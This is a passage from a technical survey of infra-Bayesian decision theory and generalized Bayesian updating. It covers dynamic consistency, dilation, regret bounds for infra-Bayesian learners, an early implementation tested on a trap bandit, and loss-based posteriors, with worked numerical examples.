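In longer problems, the payoffs in the ruled-out branches also depend on what the agent would have done there. Suppose it sees a fair coin land and must then say "heads" or "tails", without randomizing. Its credal set has two extreme members. Under one, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" either way, which has a lower expectation of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that came up.

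When the coin lands heads, the agent should therefore say "tails" if it would also have said "tails" had the coin landed tails. If it would have said "heads" in that case, the constant for the first member falls from 0.5 to 0. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0, so it should say "heads". To update correctly, the agent has to know what it would have done in situations that never arose.

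### Updating when the utility is uncertain

An ordinary Bayesian can keep her beliefs separate from her utilities. If she has learned how reliable each carrier is, her posterior stays useful even if her goals for a delivery change. An infra-Bayesian agent can't keep them separate, because the constants in its belief already contain utilities. This is awkward for a machine that is still learning what a person values.

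An infra-Bayesian agent's mistakes about outcomes that didn't happen can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an assistant bets for a person and wrongly believes that yellow would have paid her. After learning "not yellow", it bets on black. Because yellow actually pays her nothing, this plan has a lower expectation of 0, while betting on red would have had a lower expectation of 1/3. A Bayesian assistant with a single distribution would compare only red and black, so a mistake about yellow could not affect its choice.

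Revising the utility is also harder. The constant is a total over all the ruled-out branches, and the assistant generally can't use that total to calculate the one for a different utility. It has to return to its original set and repeat the update from a complete record of the evidence. If the assistant that orders deliveries learns late that the customer cares about privacy, it must reassess what she would have gained or lost in every branch its observations ruled out.

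A designer can avoid some of this by including the utility function in each outcome. An outcome then pairs a series of events with a candidate utility function, and g scores the events by that candidate. The agent can do this with a single update and can still learn which candidate is right. But the designer has to list the candidates at the start and put them on a common scale, because the agent compares them directly when it takes the worst case. If the list leaves out privacy, the assistant still has to start again when someone adds it.

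### Evidence that widens a belief

Even when an agent's plan doesn't change, conditioning each member of a set of probabilities separately can widen the range of probabilities for an event, whatever the result of the observation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) study this effect, which they call dilation, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

Suppose two coin tosses each come up heads half the time, but the second may depend on the first in an unknown way. It could always match the first, always differ from it, or do anything in between. Before either toss, the probability that the second is heads is exactly 1/2. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability ranges from 0 to 1. If the agent knew that the tosses were independent, the probability would stay at 1/2.

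Now she can choose either 40 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the second toss is heads. Before she sees the first toss, the ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she prefers it. After she sees the first toss, however it landed, the ticket's lower expectation is 0, so she takes the 40 cents. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to look. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that this conflicts with a Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision.

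The wider range fairly describes what she knows, since she has no idea how the second toss depends on the first. The trouble comes from choosing by that range alone. Under the infra-Bayesian rule, she also counts what the ticket would have been worth if the first toss had gone the other way. If the ticket is likely to lose after heads, it is equally likely to win after tails, so taking it in both cases is worth 50 cents under every member of her set. Taking the 40 cents after heads and the ticket only after tails would be worth 20 cents in the worst case, so she takes the ticket. More generally, free information can't lower the value of her best plan, because she can always plan to ignore it.

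### Allowing only some credal sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, instead keep member-by-member conditioning and take as an axiom that an agent's preferences depend only on what can still happen. They then ask which sets of distributions allow such an agent to be dynamically consistent.

A set of probability distributions is rectangular if, at every stage, its members can be recombined without leaving the set. A recombination takes the probabilities of the next piece of news from one member, and the beliefs that follow each possible piece of news from any other members. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent who chooses by lower expectations at every stage, and ignores what can no longer happen, is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it conditions each member separately.

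Ellsberg's urn fails this test. If the urn has no yellow balls, the drawn ball is certainly not yellow. If it has no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. Combining the two gives an urn in which every ball is red, but the bettor knows that only a third are. The smallest rectangular set that contains her original one lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1. Under this set, "black or yellow" is worth 0 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, so she plans to bet on red. She keeps to that plan, but only because she has discarded the fact that a third of the balls are red.

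Rectangular sets suit some problems. Under the commuter's law, the bus is late with probability between 0.06 and 0.46 every morning, whatever has happened before, so her set already allows every combination of late rates across mornings. But suppose she believes instead that the bus has one fixed late rate within that range. Her set is then not rectangular, because it excludes combinations of one rate this week with another next week. If she adds those combinations to make it rectangular, she gives up the assumption that the rate is fixed, and she can no longer learn anything about tomorrow from her records.

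Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that in other models, under standard assumptions, an agent that values plans step by step must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, its attitude to unknown probabilities can't change when it becomes better off by the same amount in every outcome.

### Should earlier plans bind an agent?

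Bayesians have a strong reason to want dynamic consistency because it is the main justification for Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff explain that an agent that maximizes expected utility stays consistent only if it updates its probabilities by that rule. Without the consistency requirement, nothing singles out one way to update a set of distributions. Epstein and Schneider add that explaining an inconsistent agent's behaviour requires specifying how it resolves the conflict between its earlier and later selves.

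Kosoy's defence is that guarantees for a learner are based on the reward its whole policy earns from the start. If the agent abandons the best policy halfway through, the guarantee for that policy no longer applies.

The opposing argument is easiest to see in the urn example. Once the bettor knows that the ball isn't yellow, she can't collect the payment for yellow. If the urn has no black balls, she is certain to lose by keeping to her plan, and it doesn't help her that she would probably have won on a different draw. A bet on red would have given her at least a 1/3 chance of winning in any urn.

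The weight this deserves seems to depend on the number of draws. Over many draws, yellow balls come up, and a bettor who always keeps to "black or yellow" wins at least 2/3 of the time on average. One who always switches to red might win only 1/3 of the time. A designer who chooses a policy for thousands of machines, or for one machine that will face thousands of decisions, should therefore want that policy to be consistent. The argument for ignoring what can no longer happen is much stronger for a decision that will be made only once.

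Hill (2020) argues that economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better definition removes its conflict with an aversion to unknown probabilities. Even if he is right, a designer who uses the usual definition still has to decide what the agent should do after observing "not yellow".

Consistency is also less appealing when the agent discovers that its original hypotheses were wrong. A plan can only prepare for evidence that the agent could imagine. One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work objected that people and other limited reasoners sometimes have to rebuild their model of the world, and that sticking to plans made under the old model might not be worth the effort. Kosoy accepts that an agent can have good reason to trust its later self more than its earlier one, for example when the later self has had time to run more computations. If the agent can foresee those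 computations, it can treat their results as evidence and update on them in the usual way. If it has to add a hypothesis it had never considered, the infra-Bayesian rule is no more help than Bayes' rule.

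## What has been proved and tested about infra-Bayesian learners?

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its original plan, so its results depend on how good that plan was. Most theorems about these agents put an upper bound on the reward they can lose while learning which laws hold. There are far fewer experiments. The first working implementation is from 2026 and handles only small problems.

### Regret against a guaranteed reward

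Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study the same repeated game as Kosoy and Pathak, in which the environment may pick any distribution that the true law allows for the learner's action. If V is the law's maximin value for one round, the learner's regret under that law over T rounds is

regret = max over environments the law allows of [ T × V − expected total reward ]

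Under the commuter's law that the late rate lies between 0.06 and 0.46, a morning on the tram adds nothing to her regret. A morning on the bus can add up to 3.7 minutes, the difference between the bus's worst case of 9.2 minutes and the tram's 5.5. If she tries the bus ten times and then always takes the tram, her regret under this law is at most 37 minutes, however long she commutes.

The aim is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T under every law in the class. This matters because several laws can be true at once, and the limit then applies to each. Suppose her class also contains the law that the late rate stays between 0.10 and 0.20, which has a maximin value of −4. If the rate stays in that range, her long-run average loss has to be 4 minutes or less. Always taking the tram would give her no regret under the wide law but 1.5 minutes a morning under the narrow one. If the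 rate leaves the narrow range, that law is false, but she is still guaranteed a long-run average loss of no more than about 5.5 minutes under the wide law.

So a learner with low regret on the whole class does about as well as the most favourable true law allows it to guarantee, without being told which law that is. It can also do better than that guarantee. If the bus is late on a steady 15 percent of mornings, for example, she loses only 3 minutes a morning by taking it.

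### Why the benchmark is not the best action in hindsight

Research on adversarial bandits, where an opponent may choose the rewards, usually compares the learner with the single action that would have earned the most over all the rounds, which is a harder test than infra-Bayesian regret. Suppose the relief driver is always punctual, so the bus is late on 6 percent of mornings and loses the commuter an average of 1.2 minutes. If her class contains only the wide law, she will always take the tram. Her infra-Bayesian regret is zero, but she loses 4.3 minutes a morning on average compared with taking the bus.

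In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) calls the maximin benchmark weaker and describes this as a trade-off of her approach. She argues that "hindsight" isn't well defined in her setting, because the environment picks an outcome only for the action the learner takes and may take that action into account. If the relief driver behaves differently when the commuter is on board, the commuter can't tell from her records of tram mornings what would have happened on the bus.

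Learning to match the best choice in hindsight can also take too long. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem by Tian and colleagues about problems that consist of repeated episodes, each with several steps. For some of these problems, the regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, suppose an opponent fixes a secret sequence of 20 left-or-right choices and gives a reward of 1 only for the whole sequence. There are about a million possible sequences, so a learner that is told only "right" or "wrong" at the end of each episode would need roughly half a million episodes to find the secret one. If the true law allows the opponent to give no reward for any sequence, the maximin value is zero, and the learner has no regret relative to that value even if it never finds the sequence.

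Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best policy in a fixed class. In bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, so a class with a million times as many policies has a thousand times the regret. Researchers have proved impossibility results for infinite classes.

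These are good reasons to accept a lower benchmark in large problems, but they don't apply to small ones. Kosoy notes that adversarial bandit methods can handle a limited number of options, which is why she chose to study large classes of options. The commuter has only two options, so a standard adversarial method could probably offer her more than an infra-Bayesian guarantee does.

### Estimate first, then decide

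*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on a model's error when the distribution of new data lies in a credal set inferred from several earlier data sets. These results cover only prediction, and a learner that acts must also decide what to try.

Appel and Kosoy adapt an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had designed for hypotheses with a single distribution. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

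1. An estimator forecasts what would follow each action.
2. The algorithm chooses a probability for each action. It wants every law that these actions couldn't distinguish from the forecast to have a maximin value close to the reward it expects to earn.
3. It draws an action with those probabilities and records the observation.
4. It discards any law whose accumulated distance from the forecasts has become too large.

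The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well step 2 can work for a given class. Roughly, it is the largest amount by which a law could beat the learner's expected reward while staying within a distance ε of the forecast on the actions the learner takes. If the coefficient is small, a law that offers much more than the learner is earning would soon show up in the data, but if it is large, the learner may be missing a much better reward and have no easy way to find out.

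Because a law contains many distributions, Appel and Kosoy had to change what "distance" means. They measure it in one direction only:

distance from forecast q to law = min over P in the law's credal set of the distance between q and P

A forecast of a 15 percent late rate lies inside the range from 6 to 46 percent, so its distance to that law is zero. The learner can't rule out the law from that forecast, even though the law also allows mornings very different from the one forecast. Appel and Kosoy also make the cutoff at ε gradual, so a law slightly farther away than ε still counts in part.

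They then prove that for every true law in the class, with ε = √(β/T),

regret ≤ 2T × coefficient(ε) + α + 2Tδ

Here β limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and a true law, α limits the total amount by which the forecasts overstate reward, and δ is the chance that either limit fails. If β grows logarithmically and the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows roughly as √T. Regret per round then shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

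The estimator works like a prediction market. Each law has an imaginary bettor who bets against the market whenever the forecast falls outside that law's credal set. The estimator sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a law is true, the forecasts can't keep straying from it, because its bettor would profit steadily and eventually own more than the total wealth. For a finite class, β is at most ln(2 × number of laws / δ). With 1,000 laws and a δ of 1 percent, this bound is 12.2, no matter how many rounds follow. That is close to what Bayesian updating achieves when one of its hypotheses is true.

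The market also needs a bettor who profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast, and Appel and Kosoy add one. Suppose that under a true law an action's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast stays within the law's credal set, so that law's bettor earns nothing and the learner keeps overestimating the reward. If each hypothesis were a single distribution, the extra bettor would be unnecessary, because an accurate forecast can't be much too optimistic.

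Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any fixed q less than 1. In other cases, their upper and lower bounds on regret leave a wide gap. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

### How large are the bounds?

Appel and Kosoy apply this to tabular episodic problems, in which a learner moves among a finite set of states and starts over after each episode. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT). The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Both expressions omit logarithmic factors.

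The new bound grows more slowly with T than Tian's but depends worse on S. One factor of H in Tian's bound comes only from a looser limit on the rewards, so the following comparison puts both bounds on the same reward scale. It also ignores constants and logarithms. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, Tian's bound drops below the largest possible loss after 40,000 episodes, and the new one does so after 400,000. The new bound becomes smaller than Tian's after about 40 million episodes. The new bound is a theoretical advance, since √T is the best rate even for much simpler problems, but Tian's gives a stronger guarantee to a designer with a few hundred thousand episodes.

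In their proof, Appel and Kosoy replace each law with a simpler one that assigns one recommended action to each state and step. The simpler law sets a lower bound on the expected sum of that action's reward and a value attached to the next state, and places no constraints on the other actions. If the original law is true, so is the simpler one, and low regret under the simpler law implies low regret under the original. A learner can therefore do well without modelling what would have happened if it had acted differently.

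Kosoy's earlier work covers problems with infinitely many options, if the laws have a linear structure. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents of one district make a fairly stable total number of leisure trips, but they choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons nobody can model, possibly including the lights themselves. Each law specifies the average total but not the split. Ordinary bandit methods fail because the split keeps changing, and adversarial ones fail because there are infinitely many possible timings and drivers may react abruptly to a small change.

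Her algorithm keeps a set of laws that fit the data and acts on the one with the highest maximin value. It repeats that law's best option until the results can rule out a good part of the set, then chooses again. The learner is optimistic about which law is true but assumes the worst about what the environment will do under that law. Kosoy proves that its regret over N rounds grows as √N, again up to logarithms, times a factor that depends on the class.

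Part of this factor measures how squarely each law's equations cut through the space of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1 and the law confines their average to a straight line. If the line is 0.9999 from the centre, the part inside the disc extends 0.014 on either side of its midpoint. If the line moves outwards by 0.0001, it touches the disc at a single point. So near the edge, an error of 0.0001 in the learner's estimate of the line causes an error about 140 times as large in what it thinks can happen. In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy shows that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

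The factor can be in the thousands, as in Kosoy's medical example, where a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms follow known formulas with unknown personal constants, and the law does not constrain the third. Kosoy gives 10 for the dimension Z of the space of laws, 5 for the number of equations, and at most 12 for a third quantity that depends on how the laws are written down. Her bound grows with Z² and is about 4,600 × √N after N months here. If a month's outcome can vary by one unit, the bound rules nothing out until about 21 million months have passed. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z, which matches the dependence on dimension in ordinary linear bandits. With a finite set of doses, their bound begins to rule outcomes out after about 72,000 months, or 6,000 years.

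These are worst-case bounds with constants left out, so they don't predict actual performance, and a real doctor could learn much faster. The theorems show that such a learner does make progress, and they describe how its regret scales.

Kosoy's results also need laws made of equations. She reports that her early attempts often led to poor regret bounds when the laws were simple inequalities on the expected reward, like the commuter's ranges.

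### Can a computer run these learners?

Neither Kosoy nor Appel and Kosoy give an efficient algorithm. The market solves an optimization problem over all its bettors in each round, and step 2 searches over the action probabilities and the laws. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm with regret of order √T on tabular problems can run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). An existing polynomial-time algorithm for the corresponding games requires observing the opponent's moves, which they consider an unnatural assumption when the opponent stands for everything the learner can't model.

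Kosoy and Pathak have since found the first tractable case. The options and the outcomes must each fill a ball, the reward must be linear, and each law must be a list of linear equations that cut the outcome ball at a steep enough angle. A simple version of their learner picks one option, repeats it for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It summarizes its data as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains the combinations of option and average outcome it treats as possible. It then chooses the option whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best.

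If the average outcome in a block falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was at least as good as the learner expected. Because the ellipsoid starts small, that expectation is at least roughly the true maximin value. If the average falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid, which can happen only a logarithmic number of times. Regret then grows as T^(2/3), and a refined version of the algorithm reduces it to √T. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have that lower bound.

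Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalizations of their case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. They describe their case as lying on the boundary of what is tractable. This weakens one argument for infra-Bayesianism. Its advocates reject Solomonoff's prior because no computer can use it, but almost none of their own learners could currently run on a problem of realistic size.

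All these theorems also assume that the learner knows its reward function, so they don't cover a machine that is still learning what a person wants.

### Which classes of laws can an agent learn?

The algorithms above don't use a prior over laws. Gelb (2025) proves a more general result for an agent that does, in the proof section to *An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*. The agent discounts later rewards at a rate γ, where a γ close to 1 means that it cares about the distant future. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains, for the classical case, that a patient agent can explore for a long time because the reward it loses by exploring becomes negligible compared with the reward that follows. A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that shrinks to zero under every law in the class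 as γ approaches 1.

Gelb shows that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law in it some weight, then the policies that are optimal on average under that prior also learn the class. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret under each law. A finite number of laws carry nearly all the prior weight, so that family's average regret vanishes too. The optimal policies' average regret is no higher, so it also vanishes. Since every law has some weight, the optimal policies' regret must then vanish under each law.

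This is reassuring for a designer worried about choosing the wrong prior, since any prior that leaves out none of the hypotheses in the class works in the limit. But the theorem assumes that the class is learnable and doesn't show which classes are. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors, which then locks behind it. One law puts all future reward behind the left door, and another puts it behind the right. Whatever the agent does, it has large regret under at least one of these laws, so the class isn't learnable and the theorem doesn't apply. Appel and Kosoy's tabular problems avoid this obstacle because each episode starts afresh. But an agent in the physical world can make mistakes it can't undo, and ordinary Bayesian learners have the same difficulty.

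### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and presented it at a 2026 workshop. It handles problems where the agent chooses among a few options and the state doesn't change. The calculation stays manageable because the agent only has to track the extreme members of an infradistribution, as with Ellsberg's urn.

Their first experiment checks the code by testing whether an agent with a single a-measure behaves like an ordinary Bayesian, as it should. In four two-armed bandits, its regret and choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

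The next test uses two arms that pay 1 or 0. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain the two probabilities lie at one particular corner of the allowed region. Some of these agents choose the first arm and can do worse.

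That comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent because, as Aryal and colleagues concede, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also pull the second arm. The experiment shows that the interval alone determines the infra-Bayesian agent's choice, while a Bayesian also needs a prior, and a strange prior can lead to a bad choice.

Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best arm in the true environment. If the first arm of the same bandit always gives a reward of 0.7 and the second 0.4, their agent never learns to switch from the second arm, so its regret grows by 0.3 at every step. They list this growing regret among their limitations. The agent has no regret relative to the maximin value of 0.4, so the result does not conflict with the theorems. But with only two arms, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, which randomizes its choices, would keep its average reward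 close to 0.4 or better and would also move to the first arm if that arm kept giving more reward.

They also test the agent on Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $1, and a predictor has put $10 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open box. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent correctly switches policy at that threshold. The agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involves choosing among whole policies but no learning. It also doesn't require a credal set with more than one member.

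### The trap bandit

The agents differed most in an experiment with two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent doesn't know which arm is which. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of giving a reward of -1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and plans for the worse of the two kinds of world, although it uses an ordinary prior for which arm is which. The Bayesian agent in the table is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

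| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the bad prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

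The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If so, the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once and then avoids it, while the badly informed Bayesian typically pulls it more than 60 times. The Bayesian would stop after the first catastrophe, since a loss of 1,000 is impossible in a safe world, but until then each uneventful pull makes it slightly more confident that the world is safe.

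This experiment doesn't test misspecification, although Aryal and colleagues present their work as a response to it. The Bayesian agent's hypothesis class includes both safe and risky worlds and both arrangements of the arms, so the problem is realizable. The agent fails because its prior gives the true hypothesis a weight of only 1/100, and it has only 100 pulls to recover. With a sensible prior, it does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

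A Bayesian agent wouldn't need a very accurate prior either. If w is the probability that the world is risky, the arm that usually gives the higher reward has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10w, and the other has 0.3. A Bayesian should therefore avoid the first arm whenever w is above 0.04. One who thought risky and safe worlds equally likely would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent throughout. The experiment shows that planning for the worst protects against a badly overconfident prior, but not that a Bayesian who was merely unsure would have done badly.

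A fairer test of the central claim would use a trap that none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describes, such as one that springs only after the agent has pulled the arm ten times in a row. A Bayesian who assumes that pulls are independent would grow more confident with each pull that the arm is safe. An infra-Bayesian agent whose law allowed a trap at any time would avoid the arm, but largely because its designer had made the law wide enough to include such a trap.

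### What does caution cost?

The bottom rows of the table support the most common complaint about maximin, that it is far too pessimistic. When only 1 percent of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's. The figure of 39.6 comes from 99 pulls of the worse arm, each adding 0.4 to the regret. The rare risky worlds don't justify this choice on average, because even allowing for them, the better arm yields 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per pull, twice as much as the arm the agent chooses.

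A defender can reply that this pessimism comes from how the designer set up the hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues combined safe and risky worlds into a single set without weights, so the agent had to plan for a risky world however unlikely it was. If they had made the safe and risky worlds two separate laws with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent would have made the same choices as the Bayesian. The regret theorems support this reply. If a class includes "the world is safe" as a separate law, an algorithm with low regret on that class must eventually earn about 0.7 per pull in a safe world, whereas a merged law requires only 0.3.

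Listing the two kinds of world separately and asking for low regret under both answers the claim that infra-Bayesian agents must always be timid, but it also gives up much of the protection that made the agent attractive in risky worlds. In a safe world, the learner has to pull the better-paying arm nearly every time in the long run. A risky world looks the same as a safe one until the first catastrophe, and about 5 percent of risky worlds would let 300 pulls of the trapped arm pass without one. So the learner will eventually suffer a catastrophe in almost every risky world. Over a million pulls, a few losses of 1,000 hardly affect its average, so the learner still counts as successful under the theorems.

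If a single catastrophe is unacceptable, the designer has to merge the two laws and lose 0.4 per pull if the world is safe. A better update rule wouldn't remove this tradeoff, because the only way to tell the two worlds apart is to pull the arm that may be trapped.

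## How does a loss-based posterior work, and is it still a belief?

Infra-Bayesian agents change what a hypothesis is. Generalized Bayesian updating keeps ordinary hypotheses and changes how the learner scores them:

posterior weight of h ∝ prior weight of h × exp( −η × total loss of h on the data )

The learner then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. The analyst chooses both the loss and the learning rate η, a positive number that sets how strongly the loss counts relative to the prior. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, the exponential equals the probability that h gave to the data, and the rule is Bayes' rule.

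### A median without a model of the delays

Suppose the commuter wants to know the median delay of her bus. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign a probability to every possible delay under each hypothesis. A generalized posterior only requires a loss that the median minimizes, such as the absolute distance between a candidate and each observed delay. She considers candidates of 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, gives each a weight of 1/4, and sets η to 0.1 per minute. On five mornings the bus is 1, 4, 5, 6 and 60 minutes late.

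| Candidate median | Total absolute loss | exp(−0.1 × loss), relative to the best | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 76 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 5 minutes | 61 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 minutes | 74 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 15 minutes | 89 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If the worst bus had been 600 minutes late instead of 60, every candidate's loss would have been 540 higher and the posterior would be the same. Squared loss would have favoured 15 minutes, because it is minimized by the mean, and the mean of the five actual delays is 15.2. The choice of loss therefore determines what she is learning about. How fast she learns it depends on η. With η at 0.01, the 5-minute candidate would have a weight of only 0.29, and with η at 1 it would have more than 0.99999.

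### Why the exponential?

*A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) argues that this is the only coherent rule of its kind. Its main requirement is that updating on Monday's delay and then on Tuesday's must give the same result as adding the two losses and updating once. Many rules fail this requirement. For example, if the rule were to divide each weight by 1 plus the loss, a candidate that lost 1 on each day would have its weight divided by 4 in two updates but by 3 in one.

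They add three milder conditions: raising a candidate's loss must lower its weight, adding the same constant to every candidate's loss must leave the weights unchanged, and discarding some candidates before the update must give the same result as discarding them afterwards.

The proof looks at the odds between two candidates, which can depend only on the prior odds and on the difference d between their losses. Now bring in a third candidate with the same loss as the second. The odds between those two stay put, so the odds of the first candidate against either of them must change by the same factor, whatever weights they started with. That factor is therefore some function g(d) of the loss difference alone. Agreement between two steps and one then requires

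g(d1 + d2) = g(d1) × g(d2)

and the only functions that satisfy this and fall as the loss rises are exponentials, exp(−η × d). Nothing in the proof determines η.

A different derivation treats the posterior as a compromise. Suppose the commuter may choose any weights q over the candidates, and wants to make the following as small as possible:

expected loss under q + KL(q, prior) / η

The first term favors putting weight on candidates that fit the data, and the second penalizes q for differing from the prior. For the five delays, three possible choices of q score as follows.

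| Choice of q | Expected loss | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the prior | 75.0 | 0 | 75.0 |
| Put all weight on 5 minutes | 61.0 | 13.9 | 74.9 |
| Generalized posterior | 66.5 | 3.9 | 70.4 |

No other q has a total below 70.4, because the total for any q equals a constant plus KL(q, generalized posterior) / η, and that divergence is zero only when q is the generalized posterior.

A different penalty would give a different posterior, so the case for the rule depends on the case for KL divergence. Bissiri and Walker had derived the KL penalty from the two-step requirement. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, derive it from a condition on unrelated problems. If the commuter is learning about both bus delays and cinema queues, and the two losses add up, she should reach the same weights whether she solves the problems together or separately.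 Within a broad family of penalties, only KL divergence has this property. McAlinn and Takanashi warn that the condition is unreasonable when a problem doesn't split into independent parts, as with ranking losses or people who influence one another in a network. Their argument also assumes that she wants to trade loss against distance from her prior, so it justifies only her choice of penalty.

### What the variants change

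The smallest departure from Bayes' rule keeps log loss and changes only η, which raises the likelihood to the power η. After one late bus, Bayes' rule moves the commuter's weights on late rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.21, 0.38 and 0.42. With η at one half, the new weights are 0.34, 0.35 and 0.30. A power below 1 makes her learn more slowly, but with enough data she will still settle on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

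Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, change that destination. Log loss punishes a hypothesis without limit for giving a low probability to something that happened, so a few extreme observations can dominate the fit. The usual remedy is to adopt a model with heavier tails. Jewson and colleagues object that this forces the analyst to distort her best description of the world in order to make the fitting procedure safe. They would rather leave the model alone and aim for a small value of some other divergence. One option is the density power divergence, which corresponds to the loss

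loss of h on x = [ sum over outcomes y of P(y | h)^(1+α) ] / (1+α) − P(x | h)^α / α

for some α above zero. Unlike log loss, this stays finite when h gave x a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, a single late bus permanently eliminates the hypothesis that the bus is never late. With α at 0.5 and η at 1, it only halves that hypothesis's odds against a late rate of 10 percent. This is sensible if "never late" is a rough model or the record might contain errors, and absurd if the commuter means it literally.

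Tolerance for freak observations is a disadvantage when rare events matter. Measured by KL divergence, the reservoir manager's hundredfold underestimate of the flood risk was already a smaller error than the commuter's mistaking a 25 percent late rate for 30 percent. Measured by the density power divergence with α at 0.5, the manager's error is only about 1 percent as large as the commuter's. A posterior that targets this divergence would give even less weight to getting the flood risk right than ordinary Bayesian updating does.

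*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019), by Jeremias Knoblauch, Jack Jewson and Theodoros Damoulas, lets the analyst choose all three parts of the optimization problem: the loss, the penalty, and the set of distributions she is willing to consider. These choices can make the posterior easier to compute or less sensitive to a bad prior. But if she replaces the KL penalty, updating in two steps generally no longer gives the same posterior as updating in one.

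Losses are also useful when a likelihood exists but nobody can calculate it. For example, a simulator of an epidemic or an economy can generate data for given settings without giving the probability of the observed data. Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, draw settings from a prior, run the simulator, and weight each run by exp(−w × loss), where the loss compares simulated with real data and w has the same role as η. In a toy problem, they tuned the loss to approximate a posterior they could also compute exactly. From 1.5 million simulator runs, they got the equivalent of about 11,000 independent samples, compared with 2,700 for the exact method.

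### Whose belief is it?

Bissiri and colleagues call the generalized posterior a valid update of belief. The belief is about the value that minimizes the expected loss, such as the true median, which exists even if every model is false. Bissiri and colleagues argue that there must be some way to update, because the commuter has prior beliefs about that value and the data are relevant to it. Jewson and colleagues add that she must be prepared to offer odds that match her posterior weights, like any other Bayesian.

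McAlinn and Takanashi reject this reading for most losses. They prove that a generalized posterior matches the posterior of some Bayesian with the same prior if and only if

loss of h on x = −(1/η) × log P(x | h) + c(x)

Here P(x | h) must be a probability distribution over x for each hypothesis, and c(x) may depend on the data but not on the hypothesis. If no such P and c exist, they call the result a decision posterior, meaning a randomized rule for choosing among the options.

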